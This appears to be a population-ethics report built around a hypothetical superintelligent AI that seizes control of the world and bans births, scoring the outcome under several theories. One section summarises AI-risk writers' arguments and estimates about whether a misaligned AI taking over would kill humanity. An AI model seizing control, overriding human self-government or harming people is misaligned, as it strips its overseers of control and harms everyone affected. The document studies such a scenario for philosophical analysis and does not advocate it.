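# A childless human custody: people live out their lives, but no one new is born

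## The scenario and the theories that value it

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Human extinction is one of its standard test cases. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill everyone alive and prevent the births of everyone who would have come later. Most people find the prospect terrible without having to ask how much of the horror comes from the deaths and how much from the missing births.

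In the childless custody thought experiment, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at nearly everything, takes control of the world. It kills no one and lets people live out decent lives, but it permits no births. This outcome is nearly as good as an ordinary human future under theories that count only the people now alive, but nearly as bad as immediate extinction under theories that also count future lives.

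### Terms of the custody

The AI spares everyone alive on the day it takes control. People keep their homes, families and friends, have enough food and medicine, and can go on working, studying or making music as they like. They die at about the ages they would have without the AI. They can no longer have children (the case ignores pregnancies already under way) or govern themselves, and no election, revolt or invention can remove the AI. The basic case assumes that people's lives are still good on balance despite these losses, and it does not specify how the AI prevents births.

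A baby born just before the takeover might live to about 120, so the custody lasts about 120 years, until the last person dies. The last school closes within two decades. Toward the end, machines look after the few very old people who remain.

This report compares the scenario with two other outcomes. In the ordinary future, humanity goes on having children and governs itself. In immediate extinction, the AI kills everyone when it takes over. The scenario also assumes that neither the AI nor anything it builds has welfare of its own. Otherwise, on theories that count welfare wherever it occurs, a galaxy of contented machines might make up for the missing humans, and the case would test something else.

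The childless custody is a constructed case. The closest published case is the "Short Future" in Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, in which some disaster ends humanity a century from now, soon after the present generation has lived out its lives. Thornley compares it with a "Good Future" in which Earth stays inhabited for a billion years, and asks what the present generation must sacrifice to get the Good Future instead. The childless custody has the same timing as the Short Future, but it has a custodian instead of a disaster and involves no sacrifice.

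### Whether an AI would spare anyone

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals depart from what its developers intended, would behave like this. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that, by default, an AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for material. But a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough to prevent this, because doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. That preference could come from training, or from trade with other powerful parties, such as aliens, who want humans to survive. Greenblatt puts the chance that such slight motives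 exist and are sufficient at around 70 percent.

An AI might still kill people because killing helps the takeover succeed. A slight motive to spare people might not save them if the AI is impatient, if rival AIs are racing for resources, or if a very capable system never acts on such a small priority. It might also lead to something much worse than the custody, such as survival in a shelter on a ruined planet. Greenblatt guesses that if a takeover happens, about half of the people now alive will die, and that the probability of extinction is about 25 percent.

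In a footnote to that estimate, Greenblatt counts as extinction any outcome in which every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover, unless humans made an informed choice to cease existing. An imposed childless custody seems to qualify. But Greenblatt's calculation of expected deaths treats extinction as the death of everyone now living, so it does not separately account for a takeover that ends the species without killing anyone.

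In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives the basic argument on the other side. An indifferent AI would take energy from both the sun and the biosphere, and it would have a motive to remove people because they could build a second superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied beneath the post that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought most societies would spend far more than that on aims as slight as treating fictional characters well. Another commenter came closest in the exchange to describing the custody. Responding to the worry about a second superintelligence, they argued that several AI guards for each person would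 need few resources compared with the person's own upkeep, and could also staff a "human habitat/retirement home".

Soares granted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans, but expected such an AI to build an optimised facsimile of them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give the example of an AI that values symmetry. Even if it found human bodies wonderfully symmetrical, it would have no use for the particular humans now alive, because it could clone the most symmetrical of them or engineer better ones, and store the results using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs likewise bred hens that lay faster and kept them in miserable conditions, and cattle farmers do not let their herds mate as they please. Soares and Yudkowsky expect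 no better from a drive to conserve humanity, like the one that moves people to protect pandas. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the same material, suggests that such a drive would mix with the AI's other preferences and might yield a new breed of humans without music or loneliness. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that an AI has to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well, and they do not expect developers to achieve that by accident.

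Their examples give reasons to doubt that an AI would keep existing people alive just because it wants humans for some purpose or wants something like the human species to continue. The custody requires concern for particular people who already exist, which is separable from those two motives. An AI that wanted to preserve the species could breed modified humans and get rid of everyone now living, while an AI averse to killing people need not want more of them to be born.

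A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests values that the second kind of AI might place on different outcomes. Killing a living human counts as a loss of 1, giving humans a star as a gain of 10, and using the star for its own ends as a gain of 1,000. Such an AI would slow its expansion to spare eight billion people, but would give them only what keeps them alive and perhaps happy. It would place no value on new births. The commenter thought this kind of AI very unlikely, at about 1 percent, and Soares and Yudkowsky would presumably agree. The ethical question remains, because a theory of value has to rank improbable outcomes as well as likely ones.

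### Whose welfare counts

Beckstead's (2013) dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A couple are deciding whether to have another child. The child would have a happy and meaningful life, and its birth would be neutral, on balance, for the parents and everyone else. The question is whether having the child would make the world better.

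On the total view, having the child would make the outcome better, because one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, whoever has it, and the couple would be adding a happy life. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) stress in *Population Ethics* that the total view treats the child's life as good in itself, apart from any joy it brings to others. It does not follow that the couple must have the child. As Beckstead observes, asking people to raise children they do not want is very demanding, and they could probably do more good by giving time or money to charity. The claim is only about which outcome is better, and it relies on impersonal value, which is value an outcome has that does not consist in being better for any particular person.

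Presentism is the view that only the welfare of people who exist at the time of choice counts. (Metaphysicians use the same word for an unrelated theory about the reality of time.) The child does not exist when the couple decide, so a presentist considers only the welfare of the parents and others already alive.

Necessitarians leave it out too, because they count only the welfare of people who will exist whichever option is chosen, and this child will exist only if the couple choose to have it. The two theories differ when the child will be born whatever the couple choose. Suppose they are choosing between two houses, one of them damp, and the same child will arrive next year whichever they buy. Presentists ignore the harm the damp would do to the child's lungs, but necessitarians count it. In a straight choice between the custody and the ordinary future, every future person's existence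 depends on the choice, so both theories count exactly the people now alive.

Presentism and necessitarianism are both person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, in a sense that each version specifies. A defender of such a view can argue that if the couple stay childless, this is worse for no one, because by stipulation it is no worse for the parents, and there is no child.

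Beckstead separates the argument behind the question into two premises. The first is that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. John Broome defends the second premise by arguing that if existing were better for a person, never existing would have been worse for that person, but then there would have been no person for it to be worse for. Together the premises imply that adding a happy person, with no effect on anyone else, does not improve the world. The first premise excludes very little without the second. Thornley notes that a believer in the total view could accept the first premise if they think existence can be better for a person than non-existence.

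Person-affecting views have intuitive support. In another of Beckstead's cases, a philanthropist can pay either for surgery that restores the sight of ten blind people or for couples to have ten children they otherwise wouldn't have. Most people would pay for the surgery, even though adding up benefits seems to favour having the children, who would gain sight along with everything else in a good life.

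The same argument causes trouble when the life would be a terrible one. Suppose the couple know that their child would live for a few years in pain that no one can relieve. If existence cannot be better for a child than non-existence, it cannot be worse either, so creating this child does not make the world worse, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. Many philosophers therefore adopt a strict asymmetric view, on which creating miserable lives makes things worse but creating good lives does not make things better. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill say that a principled basis for the asymmetry is notoriously difficult to find. Beckstead also describes moderate views, which give some weight to people whose existence is not already settled, though less than to others. Even a small weight can matter a great deal when the number of possible future people is very large, so the custody tests strict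 presentism most severely.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Theories about whose welfare counts lead to theories about what makes extinction bad. The philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the later state in which no humans exist. The distinction is modelled on the one between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad in so far as it involves suffering or involuntary early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, the badness of extinction is just the badness of this process. On further-loss views, the state matters too, because a world without people lacks something of value. Torres also identifies a third camp, the pro-extinctionists, who think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them condemn any violent means of bringing it about.

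Torres illustrates the main disagreement with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over the course of a week. Equivalence theorists and further-loss theorists agree that things get worse as people die. Once the last person dies, equivalence theorists hold that things get no worse, while further-loss theorists count a large additional loss. Parfit famously illustrated the size of that loss by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. Torres, who leans toward an equivalence view, replies that the murder of eight billion people would be bad enough to justify great efforts at prevention, even without considering those who would never be born.

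Presentism yields an equivalence view, since no one who exists at the time of choice will be around to suffer from the later absence of humans. The total view yields a further-loss view, but other theories can too, because a further loss need not be a loss of welfare. Some writers regret the end of art, friendship and science, and others regret the disappearance of what may be the only moral agents in the universe. A person could therefore reject presentism because of what it implies about the custody and still doubt that value is the sum of happy lives.

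Most imagined extinctions involve a process so dreadful that it obscures the disagreement about the state of being extinct. The custody removes the early deaths and most of the suffering from the process, but it ends in the same world without people as a massacre would, some 120 years later. An equivalence theorist can still object to the loss of self-government and the ban on children, because these harm living people, but cannot object to the absence of people afterward.

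### Two readings of the verdict

Presentists, then, have to rate the custody nearly as high as the ordinary future. Some readers will conclude that presentism is false, because the end of humanity under a machine's supervision is obviously far worse than humanity continuing to govern itself and raise children. Beckstead argues similarly that strict person-affecting views have obviously implausible implications about extinction. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill say more bluntly that a view on which a universe of flourishing lives isn't better than a barren rock is arguably too nihilistic to take seriously. Neither work discusses the custody, but the case makes their objection harder to answer, since presentists can't point to mass death to explain why the outcome is bad.

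The alternative is to accept the presentist verdict within its scope. For the eight billion people alive at the takeover, the custody may be almost as good as the ordinary future, and a theory that considers only their welfare correctly implies this. Anything else wrong with the custody must then be a matter of impersonal value, and the gap between the presentist's rating and the total view's rating shows how much of the badness of extinction depends on that value. On this view, presentism is a correct account of one part of the good and is mistaken only if taken as an account of the whole.

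These readings overlap, since anyone who takes the second and believes that impersonal value is real must also give up presentism as a complete theory. They differ over what a person's dismay at the custody proves. The reductio works only if the dismay is a response to the generations who never arrive. A presentist can answer that people are dismayed because an AI has taken power from people who did not consent and has forbidden them children, and that the phrase "decent lives" leaves out how badly this might hurt them. Changing one feature of the case at a time can test this answer. For example, if everyone had freely chosen childlessness, there would be no coercion, and a person who still found the outcome nearly as bad as a massacre would have to explain that judgment by the missing generations.

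## The basic case: what the childless custody is worth on each theory

Three quantities are enough to work out how good the custody is on each theory. Let E be the welfare that people now alive would have over the rest of their lives in the ordinary future. Let L be the fraction of E that they lose in the custody, and let F be the welfare of everyone born later in the ordinary future. Immediate extinction, assumed here to be painless, has a value of zero because nobody has any welfare after it.

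On presentism, the ordinary future is worth E and the custody is worth (1 − L)E, so the custody keeps a share 1 − L of that value. E cancels out, so a presentist doesn't need to know how many people are alive or how long they have left to calculate this share. On the total view, the ordinary future is worth E + F. The custody is still worth (1 − L)E because nobody is born in it, so its share is (1 − L)E / (E + F).

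These shares depend on where the zero is, and here it is painless extinction. A violent massacre would be worse, so measuring from there would add the same amount to the value of both the custody and the ordinary future, bringing each share closer to 1. With the zero at painless extinction, 1 minus the share is how bad the custody is as a fraction of how bad extinction is.

The simplest unit of welfare is a year of good life, counted the same for everyone. *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from the French demographic institute INED, puts the world population in 2026 at 8.3 billion and life expectancy at 73.8 years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates that people have 40 years left, which he gets by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of roughly 73 and rounding. That is probably a little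 low, since people who have reached 30 can expect to live past the average at birth, but it is close enough here. Multiplying the population by 40 years gives an E of about 332 billion years of life.

Suppose L is 0.1, as if each person lost four of their forty years. The custody is then worth 299 billion years, or 90 percent of the ordinary future on presentism. This value of L is an assumption. The true value depends on how much people mind the coercion and knowing that nobody will come after them, and on what they could have had instead. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom points out that some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from radical life extension. The basic case leaves out the possibility that only the ordinary future would offer them this. If so, L would be far above 0.1, and presentists would value the custody much less.

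### A century of births, or ten million years of them

To apply the total view, we also need a figure for F. INED gives 16 births per thousand people in 2026, or about 133 million babies a year. If that many babies were born every year for a century and then births stopped, 13.3 billion more people would live an average of 73.8 years each, and F would be about 980 billion years. At that lifespan, 133 million births a year would sustain a population of 9.8 billion. This is close to the UN projection. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

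With this F, the custody is worth 299 billion years, or 23 percent of the ordinary future's 1,312 billion. Making the custody more pleasant would raise that share only slightly, to 25 percent even if nobody lost anything by living in it.

Each year of births adds about 9.8 billion years of life to the ordinary future, so 34 years of births add as much welfare as everyone now alive has left. On the total view, the custody is worth less than half as much as the ordinary future if births would otherwise have continued for more than 27 years. It becomes nearly as bad as extinction only over a much longer period, and is worth 1 percent of the ordinary future if births would have continued at today's rate for about 3,000 years. Someone who holds the total view but expects humanity to last only another century should think the custody about three quarters as bad as extinction.

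Most estimates of F are far larger than a century of births. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) objected to measuring a nuclear war only by the people it would kill. He estimated that some 500 trillion people were yet to be born, assuming a static population, lives of about 100 years, and a span of ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. By this measure, he wrote, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. On these figures, F is about 50 quadrillion years of life, and the custody is worth six millionths of the ordinary future.

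In the smallest scenario in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century, which gives 100 trillion future people. In the scenario where humanity settles the Milky Way, the number is 10^36, even without digital minds. The table below leaves out space settlement because F is already large enough without it. The break-even weight column is for the next part of the argument.

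| Births in the ordinary future | F, in years of life | Custody's share on presentism | Custody's share on the total view | Break-even weight, E/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One century at today's rate | 980 billion | 90% | 23% | 0.34 |
| 100 trillion people (Greaves and MacAskill) | 7.4 quadrillion | 90% | 40 millionths | 1 in 22,000 |
| 500 trillion people (Sagan) | 50 quadrillion | 90% | 6 millionths | 1 in 150,000 |

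F could also be small without any catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill mention a conjecture that the population will decline indefinitely after about 2100, because richer societies have fewer children. If annual births halved every thirty years from now on, fewer than six billion more people would be born, and the custody would be worth 39 percent as much as the ordinary future on the total view.

Nobody knows which of these futures is the right comparison, so a believer in the total view would normally use the expected value of F, weighting each possible future by its probability. The large futures then account for most of it. Greaves and MacAskill observe that a 50 percent chance of no future people at all only halves the expected number, whereas a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes it a hundred times what ten billion per century for a million years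 would give. Anyone who gives even a small probability to a very long future will therefore end up near the bottom of the table.

### Giving future lives a smaller weight

Many people want to count future lives without letting them outweigh everything else. They can multiply F by a weight w between 0 and 1. The ordinary future is then worth E + wF, and the custody's value as a share of that is (1 − L)E / (E + wF). Setting w to 0 gives the presentist's answer, and setting it to 1 gives the total view's.

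The break-even weight is the w at which the lost births matter as much as everyone now alive. This means wF = E, so w = E/F. The weight is about a third if the ordinary future contains one more century of births, and about 1 in 150,000 if it contains Sagan's 500 trillion people.

The same formula gives the impersonal share of the badness of extinction. Extinction destroys E + wF, where E is the loss to people who exist and wF is the impersonal loss. The impersonal share is therefore wF / (E + wF), which is one half at the break-even weight. At full weight, it is 75 percent with a century of births and more than 99.999 percent with Sagan's estimate. Philosophers who think that existing can benefit a person would call wF a personal loss too, but, as Beckstead notes, they do not give future people any less weight.

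Even a very small weight on future people can decide the matter if F is large. Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"* is a debate between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. The utilitarian compares preventing 10,000 untimely deaths today with lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. If the expected number of future people is 10^16, the reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives. Choosing to prevent the deaths would mean counting present people more than 10,000 times as much as future ones.

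Suppose someone accepts that ratio and sets w at 1 in 10,000. If the ordinary future contains a century of births, the custody is worth 90 percent as much as that future. With Sagan's F, it is worth less than 6 percent as much. Two people who agree about the moral importance of future lives could therefore disagree about whether the custody is a mild loss or a catastrophe, because they expect humanity to last for different lengths of time.

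Beckstead argues that w, the weight on future lives, must be at least 50 percent. He uses a case of Parfit's in which there is money for only one of two medical programmes. One would screen pregnant women for a condition that harms the child they are carrying, and treat it. The other would screen women who plan to conceive, and advise those with a temporary condition to wait two months. Each would result in a thousand fewer children with the same disability. The first programme helps children who would exist anyway, but the second changes who is born, because women who wait two months conceive a different child. Most people think the programmes equally good. Beckstead adds that even someone who prefers the first would find it hard to keep preferring it if it prevented only half as many disabilities. At a weight of 50 percent, a single century of births outweighs everyone now alive, and the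 custody is worth 36 percent of the ordinary future.

*The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius 2003) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Julian Savulescu that leads to the same number in a different way. The proposal counts everyone's welfare, but it also treats an outcome as worse when people in it have a legitimate complaint because they are worse off than they could have been. If each complaint counts for exactly as much as the welfare the person has lost, every loss to an existing person counts twice, once as lost welfare and once as a complaint. People who are never born cannot complain, so their missing welfare counts only once, which is equivalent to setting w at one half.

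Beckstead's argument does not fully cover the custody. The medical programmes lead to the same number of births and differ only in how well the children's lives go, whereas the custody prevents the births. Someone could care fully about how well future people live without caring whether there are any. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian takes this position on climate change. He concedes that cutting emissions changes who will be born, but holds that it is still good for better-off people to exist instead of worse-off ones, and that adding more people is neutral.

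The utilitarian replies with three possible worlds. In the first, five billion future people have lives that rate 8 out of 10. In the second, those lives rate 8.1 and another five billion people have lives that rate 7. In the third, all ten billion lives rate 8. The second world seems better than the first, because the original people are better off and the additional people are supposed to be neutral. The third seems better than the second, because half the people lose a little and the others gain a lot. But then the third must be better than the first, and those two differ only by five billion additional people. The non-utilitarian is puzzled and suspects a mistake, but cannot find it. The argument is a challenge for anyone who sets w at exactly 0 for additional people, but it does not establish how far above 0 w should be.

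### Children who will exist whatever happens

In the basic case, every later birth depends on the choice, so necessitarians count the same 8.3 billion people as presentists and reach the same 90 percent.

The two views would agree about most large choices even without a ban on births. Bostrom explains in *Astronomical Waste* that any action with a significant effect on the future will probably change which sperm fertilise which eggs, and therefore who is born. So there are typically no future people who would exist regardless of which action we take.

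Presentism and necessitarianism count different people only if the custody begins after a delay. Suppose someone chooses a setting today for a hidden program that will lie dormant for twenty years and then, depending on the setting, do nothing, start the custody or painlessly kill everyone. Nobody else knows about it, so people meet and have children as they would anyway. About 2.7 billion children are born during those twenty years, and they are the same children under every setting. A presentist choosing the setting today ignores them, while a necessitarian counts them in full.

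When the program becomes active, the people alive today will have roughly 166 billion years of life left in total, if each has used up twenty of their forty years. The children will have about 170 billion. Suppose the custody reduces the remaining welfare of the people alive today by 10 percent and that of the children by 30 percent, because the children lose the chance to have families and will end their lives in an emptying world. If painless extinction at the twenty-year mark counts as zero, presentists still rate the custody at 90 percent of the ordinary future, while necessitarians rate it at 80 percent.

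The necessitarian has the stronger position here. The children will be as real as anyone else when the custody begins, and they differ from the people the presentist counts only in being born after the choice is made. Beckstead gives a medical example of the same fault in presentism. If fetuses are not yet people, presentists should prefer a programme that stops mothers from passing HIV to children already born over one that protects unborn children, even if the second would prevent significantly more infections.

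But necessitarianism has a weakness of its own: adding an option can change how it rates the existing ones. If the program had a fourth setting that stopped all births today, the 2.7 billion children would not exist under that setting. Their existence would then depend on which option is chosen, so the necessitarian would have to stop counting them. The rating of the delayed custody would go back up to 90 percent, even though neither it nor the ordinary future had changed and nobody need intend to use the new setting.

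One way to avoid this is to compare outcomes two at a time, using the "constituency principle" that John Broome states in *The Value of a Person*. On this principle, one state is better than another if and only if it is better for the people who exist in both. The children exist in both the delayed custody and the ordinary future, so they count in that comparison whatever the program's other settings.

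Comparing outcomes in pairs can produce a circle. Arrhenius describes three outcomes, each containing a different two of three groups of people, so any two outcomes share only one group. The group shared by the first and second outcomes is better off in the second, the group shared by the second and third is better off in the third, and the group shared by the third and first is better off in the first. The second outcome is then better than the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third, so none of them is best. The custody does not create such a circle on its own, because all of its inhabitants also exist in the ordinary future, but a theory has to handle the other cases too.

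Beckstead's classification also includes actualism, which disregards only people who will never actually exist. On this view, the value of the custody relative to the ordinary future depends on which of the two happens. If the AI imposes the custody, the missing generations never exist, so they don't count, and the custody is 90 percent as good as the ordinary future. If humanity gets the ordinary future instead, with one more century of births, those generations are actual people who count, and the custody would have been only 23 percent as good.

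### Judging the custody at a later date

A related problem for presentism is that its judgement of the same outcome can change over time, because people who do not count today will count once they are born. In *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* (2022), tlevin describes a student who cared about "kids going hungry today, not hypothetical future people." tlevin answered with a case about helping kindergarten children who had not yet been born when the work was done, and the student seemed fairly convinced. It is hard to believe that the children's welfare gave nobody a reason to do the work until they were born.

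In 2026, a presentist says that the custody would be nearly as good as the ordinary future. Suppose humanity gets the ordinary future, and by 2150 billions of people are alive, none of whom existed in 2026. If presentists then count the people who exist in their own time, they will find that no one they now care about would have existed under the custody. The objection is that presentists judge the same two outcomes differently depending on when they compare them.

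The presentist can reply that the theory is meant for judging choices, not outcomes viewed from no particular date, and that the people who count are those who exist when the choice is made. For the choice made in 2026, those are the people of 2026, even when someone looks back on it from 2150. People in 2150 may be glad to be alive, but this does not show that the custody would have been bad for them, because under it they would never have existed. Parents reason similarly when they love a child deeply without thinking they had a duty to conceive it.

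This reply works for the births the custody prevents, because those people will never exist to complain, but it fails for harm to people who will exist. If a hidden bomb were set today to painlessly kill everyone on Earth in 2150, a presentist deciding now whether to defuse it would have no reason to do so, since everyone now alive will be dead by then. A presentist in 2149 would have a very strong reason to stop it. Both would be applying the theory correctly, and the first could foresee what the second would think.

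A presentist who finds this intolerable can become a necessitarian. If the bomb stays hidden, the same people will be alive in 2150 whether or not someone defuses it beforehand, so their deaths count from the start. The generations missing from the custody still don't count, because they would exist only if the AI allowed births, so the custody is still worth 90 percent of the ordinary future.

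## A version forced on everyone: mass sterilisation

In Beckstead's Mass Sterilization case, terrorists engineer a contagious, incurable virus and spread it worldwide. The virus sterilises everyone who catches it but causes no other health problems, and within 150 years no humans exist.

Humanity ends in the same way and at about the same pace as in the childless custody. But no AI is in charge, so people still govern themselves. The only things they lose are children and whatever depends on children. This case therefore helps estimate L, the share of their remaining welfare that people lose in the custody, which was assumed to be 10 percent in the basic case.

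Beckstead uses the virus against strict asymmetric views, but the objection applies equally to presentism. He grants that such views can explain why the terrorists act wrongly, since many living people want to have children or want civilisation to continue. But he argues that these views still "cannot tell the whole story", because they cannot count the end of civilisation as a great loss in itself. The objection does not apply to views that give future people a reduced weight.

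### What a presentist can hold against the virus

Presentists can explain much of what is wrong with mass sterilisation. A woman of 25 who hoped for two children will have none. Her parents will have no grandchildren from her, and they will watch her grieve. Parents of a six-year-old cannot have any further children they wanted, and they know that their child will never have children.

Many projects also need successors. A farmer may be improving land for the next generation, and the last few hundred speakers of a language may be trying to pass it on. Whether it is bad for someone if their project fails after they die depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists only of experiences, the failure is bad for people only to the extent that they foresee it and mind. If welfare includes getting what one wants, a presentist can count a living person's wish that humanity should continue, even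 though humanity will end only after that person has died. A presentist who accepts this second view and thinks people care intensely about humanity's survival could conclude that L is large.

The terrorists also violate everyone's right to control their own body, including the rights of people who never wanted children. This makes their act wrong, but it doesn't settle how much worse the outcome is. If they infected only one seventy-year-old man, who wanted no more children and never found out, they would wrong him without making his life go worse. If the worldwide virus instead arose by natural mutation, nobody would violate anyone's rights, but people would still lose the ability to have children and humanity would end on the same date. Anyone who finds the natural epidemic almost as bad as the attack must be objecting mainly to something other than the violation of rights.

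Presentism only compares outcomes, so its defenders can condemn the terrorists as harshly as anyone and still rate the outcome only moderately worse than the ordinary future. Beckstead's claim is also about outcomes, since he says at the start of his dissertation that he uses words like "better" and "important" there only to refer to good and bad consequences for the world. By that standard, a presentist who wants to call mass sterilisation a catastrophe needs to find a very large loss of welfare among people now alive.

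### How much people lose by not having children

The closest evidence comes from people who wanted children and did not have them, especially those whose fertility treatment, such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF), failed. *Long-term adjustment to unmet parenthood goals* (Gameiro and Finnigan, 2017) pooled studies that compared people at least a year after failed treatment with people whose treatment had worked or who had become parents in some other way.

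Mental health was about half a standard deviation worse after failed treatment than in the comparison group. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) The gap in wellbeing, which includes life satisfaction, was about a third of a standard deviation once Gameiro and Finnigan left out one outlying study. This means the average person after failed treatment had higher wellbeing than about 37 percent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 percent expected if there were no gap. The mental health studies differed widely in their results. Studies with small effects may also have gone unpublished, but correcting for this only reduced the average mental health gap from 0.50 to 0.46 standard deviations.

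People whose treatment fails might have been worse off anyway. To address this problem, Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Infertility*, used Swedish population registers to follow childless women who conceived after beginning fertility treatment. They compared women whose first pregnancy ended in a birth with those who had a miscarriage or stillbirth. Doctors can rarely predict these losses, so chance plays a part in which women have a child. About a quarter of the women had taken antidepressants or anti-anxiety drugs before the pregnancy. Those who lost the pregnancy and still had no child five years later were 48 percent more likely to have taken them than those whose first pregnancy succeeded, a difference of about 12 percentage points. After ten years, 30 percent of the couples who remained childless had divorced, against 20 percent of those whose first pregnancy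 succeeded. Grief over a lost pregnancy probably doesn't explain these results, because the researchers found similar effects when they compared women who conceived soon after starting treatment with women who did not.

The review *Psychological aspects of infertility* cites a study in which 17 percent of couples had separated 10 to 14 years after treatment, fewer than in the general population. But couples who go through fertility treatment together may already be unusually committed. The Swedish comparison is more informative because both groups had sought treatment.

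Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad (2025), in *Career, Family, and IVF*, found that women in Australia who remained childless after starting IVF were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to use mental health drugs than women who had a child. The gap peaked in the second or third year and then slowly narrowed. It is smaller than the Swedish gap partly because the Australian figure covers drug use within a single year, while the Swedish figure includes anyone who has ever taken such a drug and so can't fall when people recover. The Australian measure is therefore a better guide to how much welfare people lose over a lifetime.

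Many people eventually stop wanting a child. Gameiro and Finnigan cite three studies in which 44 percent still wanted a child three to five years after treatment, 25 percent after ten years, and 6 percent after 11 to 17 years. In interviews, people described intense grief and anger at first, and later a sense of having survived and grown. Those who found other goals tended to adjust better. But the pooled studies did not show the gap in mental health or wellbeing shrinking significantly over time, perhaps because there were too few studies to detect a change.

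OUPblog reports that childless women who still wanted a child were 2.8 times as likely to have worse mental health as childless women who did not. Among women who already had children, the ratio was 1.5. The wish for a child may cause the distress, but depression may also make the wish harder to give up.

Surveys of the general population find less harm. *How a Mismatch Between Actual and Desired Fertility Relates to Well-Being* (Buchinger, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of children that 23,843 German adults aged 18 to 100 had with the number they wanted. According to PsyPost's *Not having children isn't linked to lower happiness*, people without children were no less happy, but people with more children than they had wanted were less happy. The data come from a single point in time, so some of the people surveyed may have got over their disappointment decades earlier.

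### From effect sizes to a value for L

These results give a rough value for L. Suppose people rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The wellbeing gap of 0.32 standard deviations found by Gameiro and Finnigan is then a loss of 0.64 points. That is 9 percent of an average person's welfare if a life rated 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, or 21 percent if that neutral point is 4.

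About half the world's population is under 30, and because they have longer left to live, they have about two thirds of the remaining years of life. If everyone under 30 suffered the full loss until death and nobody older lost anything, L would be between 6 and 14 percent. This overstates the loss to young people who don't want children or who would get over it. It also leaves out the loss to older people who still want children or grandchildren.

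The 10 percent assumed in the basic case is near the middle of this range, although L also has to cover the loss of self-government in the custody. Even if the true loss were three times the upper estimate, a presentist would rate mass sterilisation at 57 percent of the ordinary future. It would be nearly as bad as extinction only if most people found the rest of their lives barely worth living.

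What couples will pay for IVF also suggests a modest loss. Swedish public insurance stops covering IVF when a woman reaches a certain age, and the rate at which childless women start treatment then halves. Bögl and colleagues infer that couples would pay at most about four months' disposable income for a course of IVF with a 40 percent chance of a child. At that rate, a guaranteed child would be worth about ten months' income, or 2 percent of a couple's income over forty years. This almost certainly understates what people would lose, because some couples cannot raise the money and IVF is unpleasant. People might also demand far more to give up their fertility than they could pay for treatment.

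### When nobody else has children either

All these studies are about people who remain childless while most people around them have children, and some of the harm comes from that contrast. Gameiro and Finnigan describe people who lost touch with friends because they had no parenthood to share, women who avoided places where they would see children, and others who felt abnormal because they had not become mothers. *Childlessness*, an analysis of how researchers use the concept, also lists ostracism and threats of divorce or of the husband taking a second wife. If everyone were sterile, there would be much less reason to exclude anyone for having no children, and in time there would be no children to avoid seeing.

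The people in these studies are also not typical. They wanted children enough to go through treatment, which does harm of its own. Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad estimate that going through IVF reduced women's annual income by about 14 percent even when they remained childless. People sterilised by a virus would not go through the injections and repeated failures, and many of them would never have wanted children.

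But universal sterility would remove some of the ways people now cope. *The Psychological Impact of In Vitro Fertilization (IVF)*, a review, reports that several years after treatment, both adoptive and biological parents were better adjusted than people who remained childless. After the virus, there would soon be no children left to adopt. People could not become devoted aunts or uncles to a new generation, and a career in teaching would last only until the youngest children grew up. People in the existing studies may have recovered partly by pursuing such goals. These studies also can't measure distress at being the last generation, because other people's children will outlive the participants.

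It is unclear whether certainty would make the loss easier to bear. Some women in Gameiro and Finnigan's review kept hoping until menopause, and an incurable virus would end that hope at once. But in the IVF review, recognising infertility as permanent was associated with greater long-term distress among couples who gave up treatment. Those couples may have stopped because they were already more distressed, so this is weak evidence about the effects of certainty.

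Material losses would depend on who was left to work. The interviewees whose treatment had failed worried about loneliness in old age, but they could still expect younger people to staff hospitals and grow food. After the virus, the workforce would shrink until the very old had to look after one another, which could greatly increase L in Beckstead's case. The shrinking workforce matters much less in the custody, where machines provide food and care.

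### Asking people how bad extinction is

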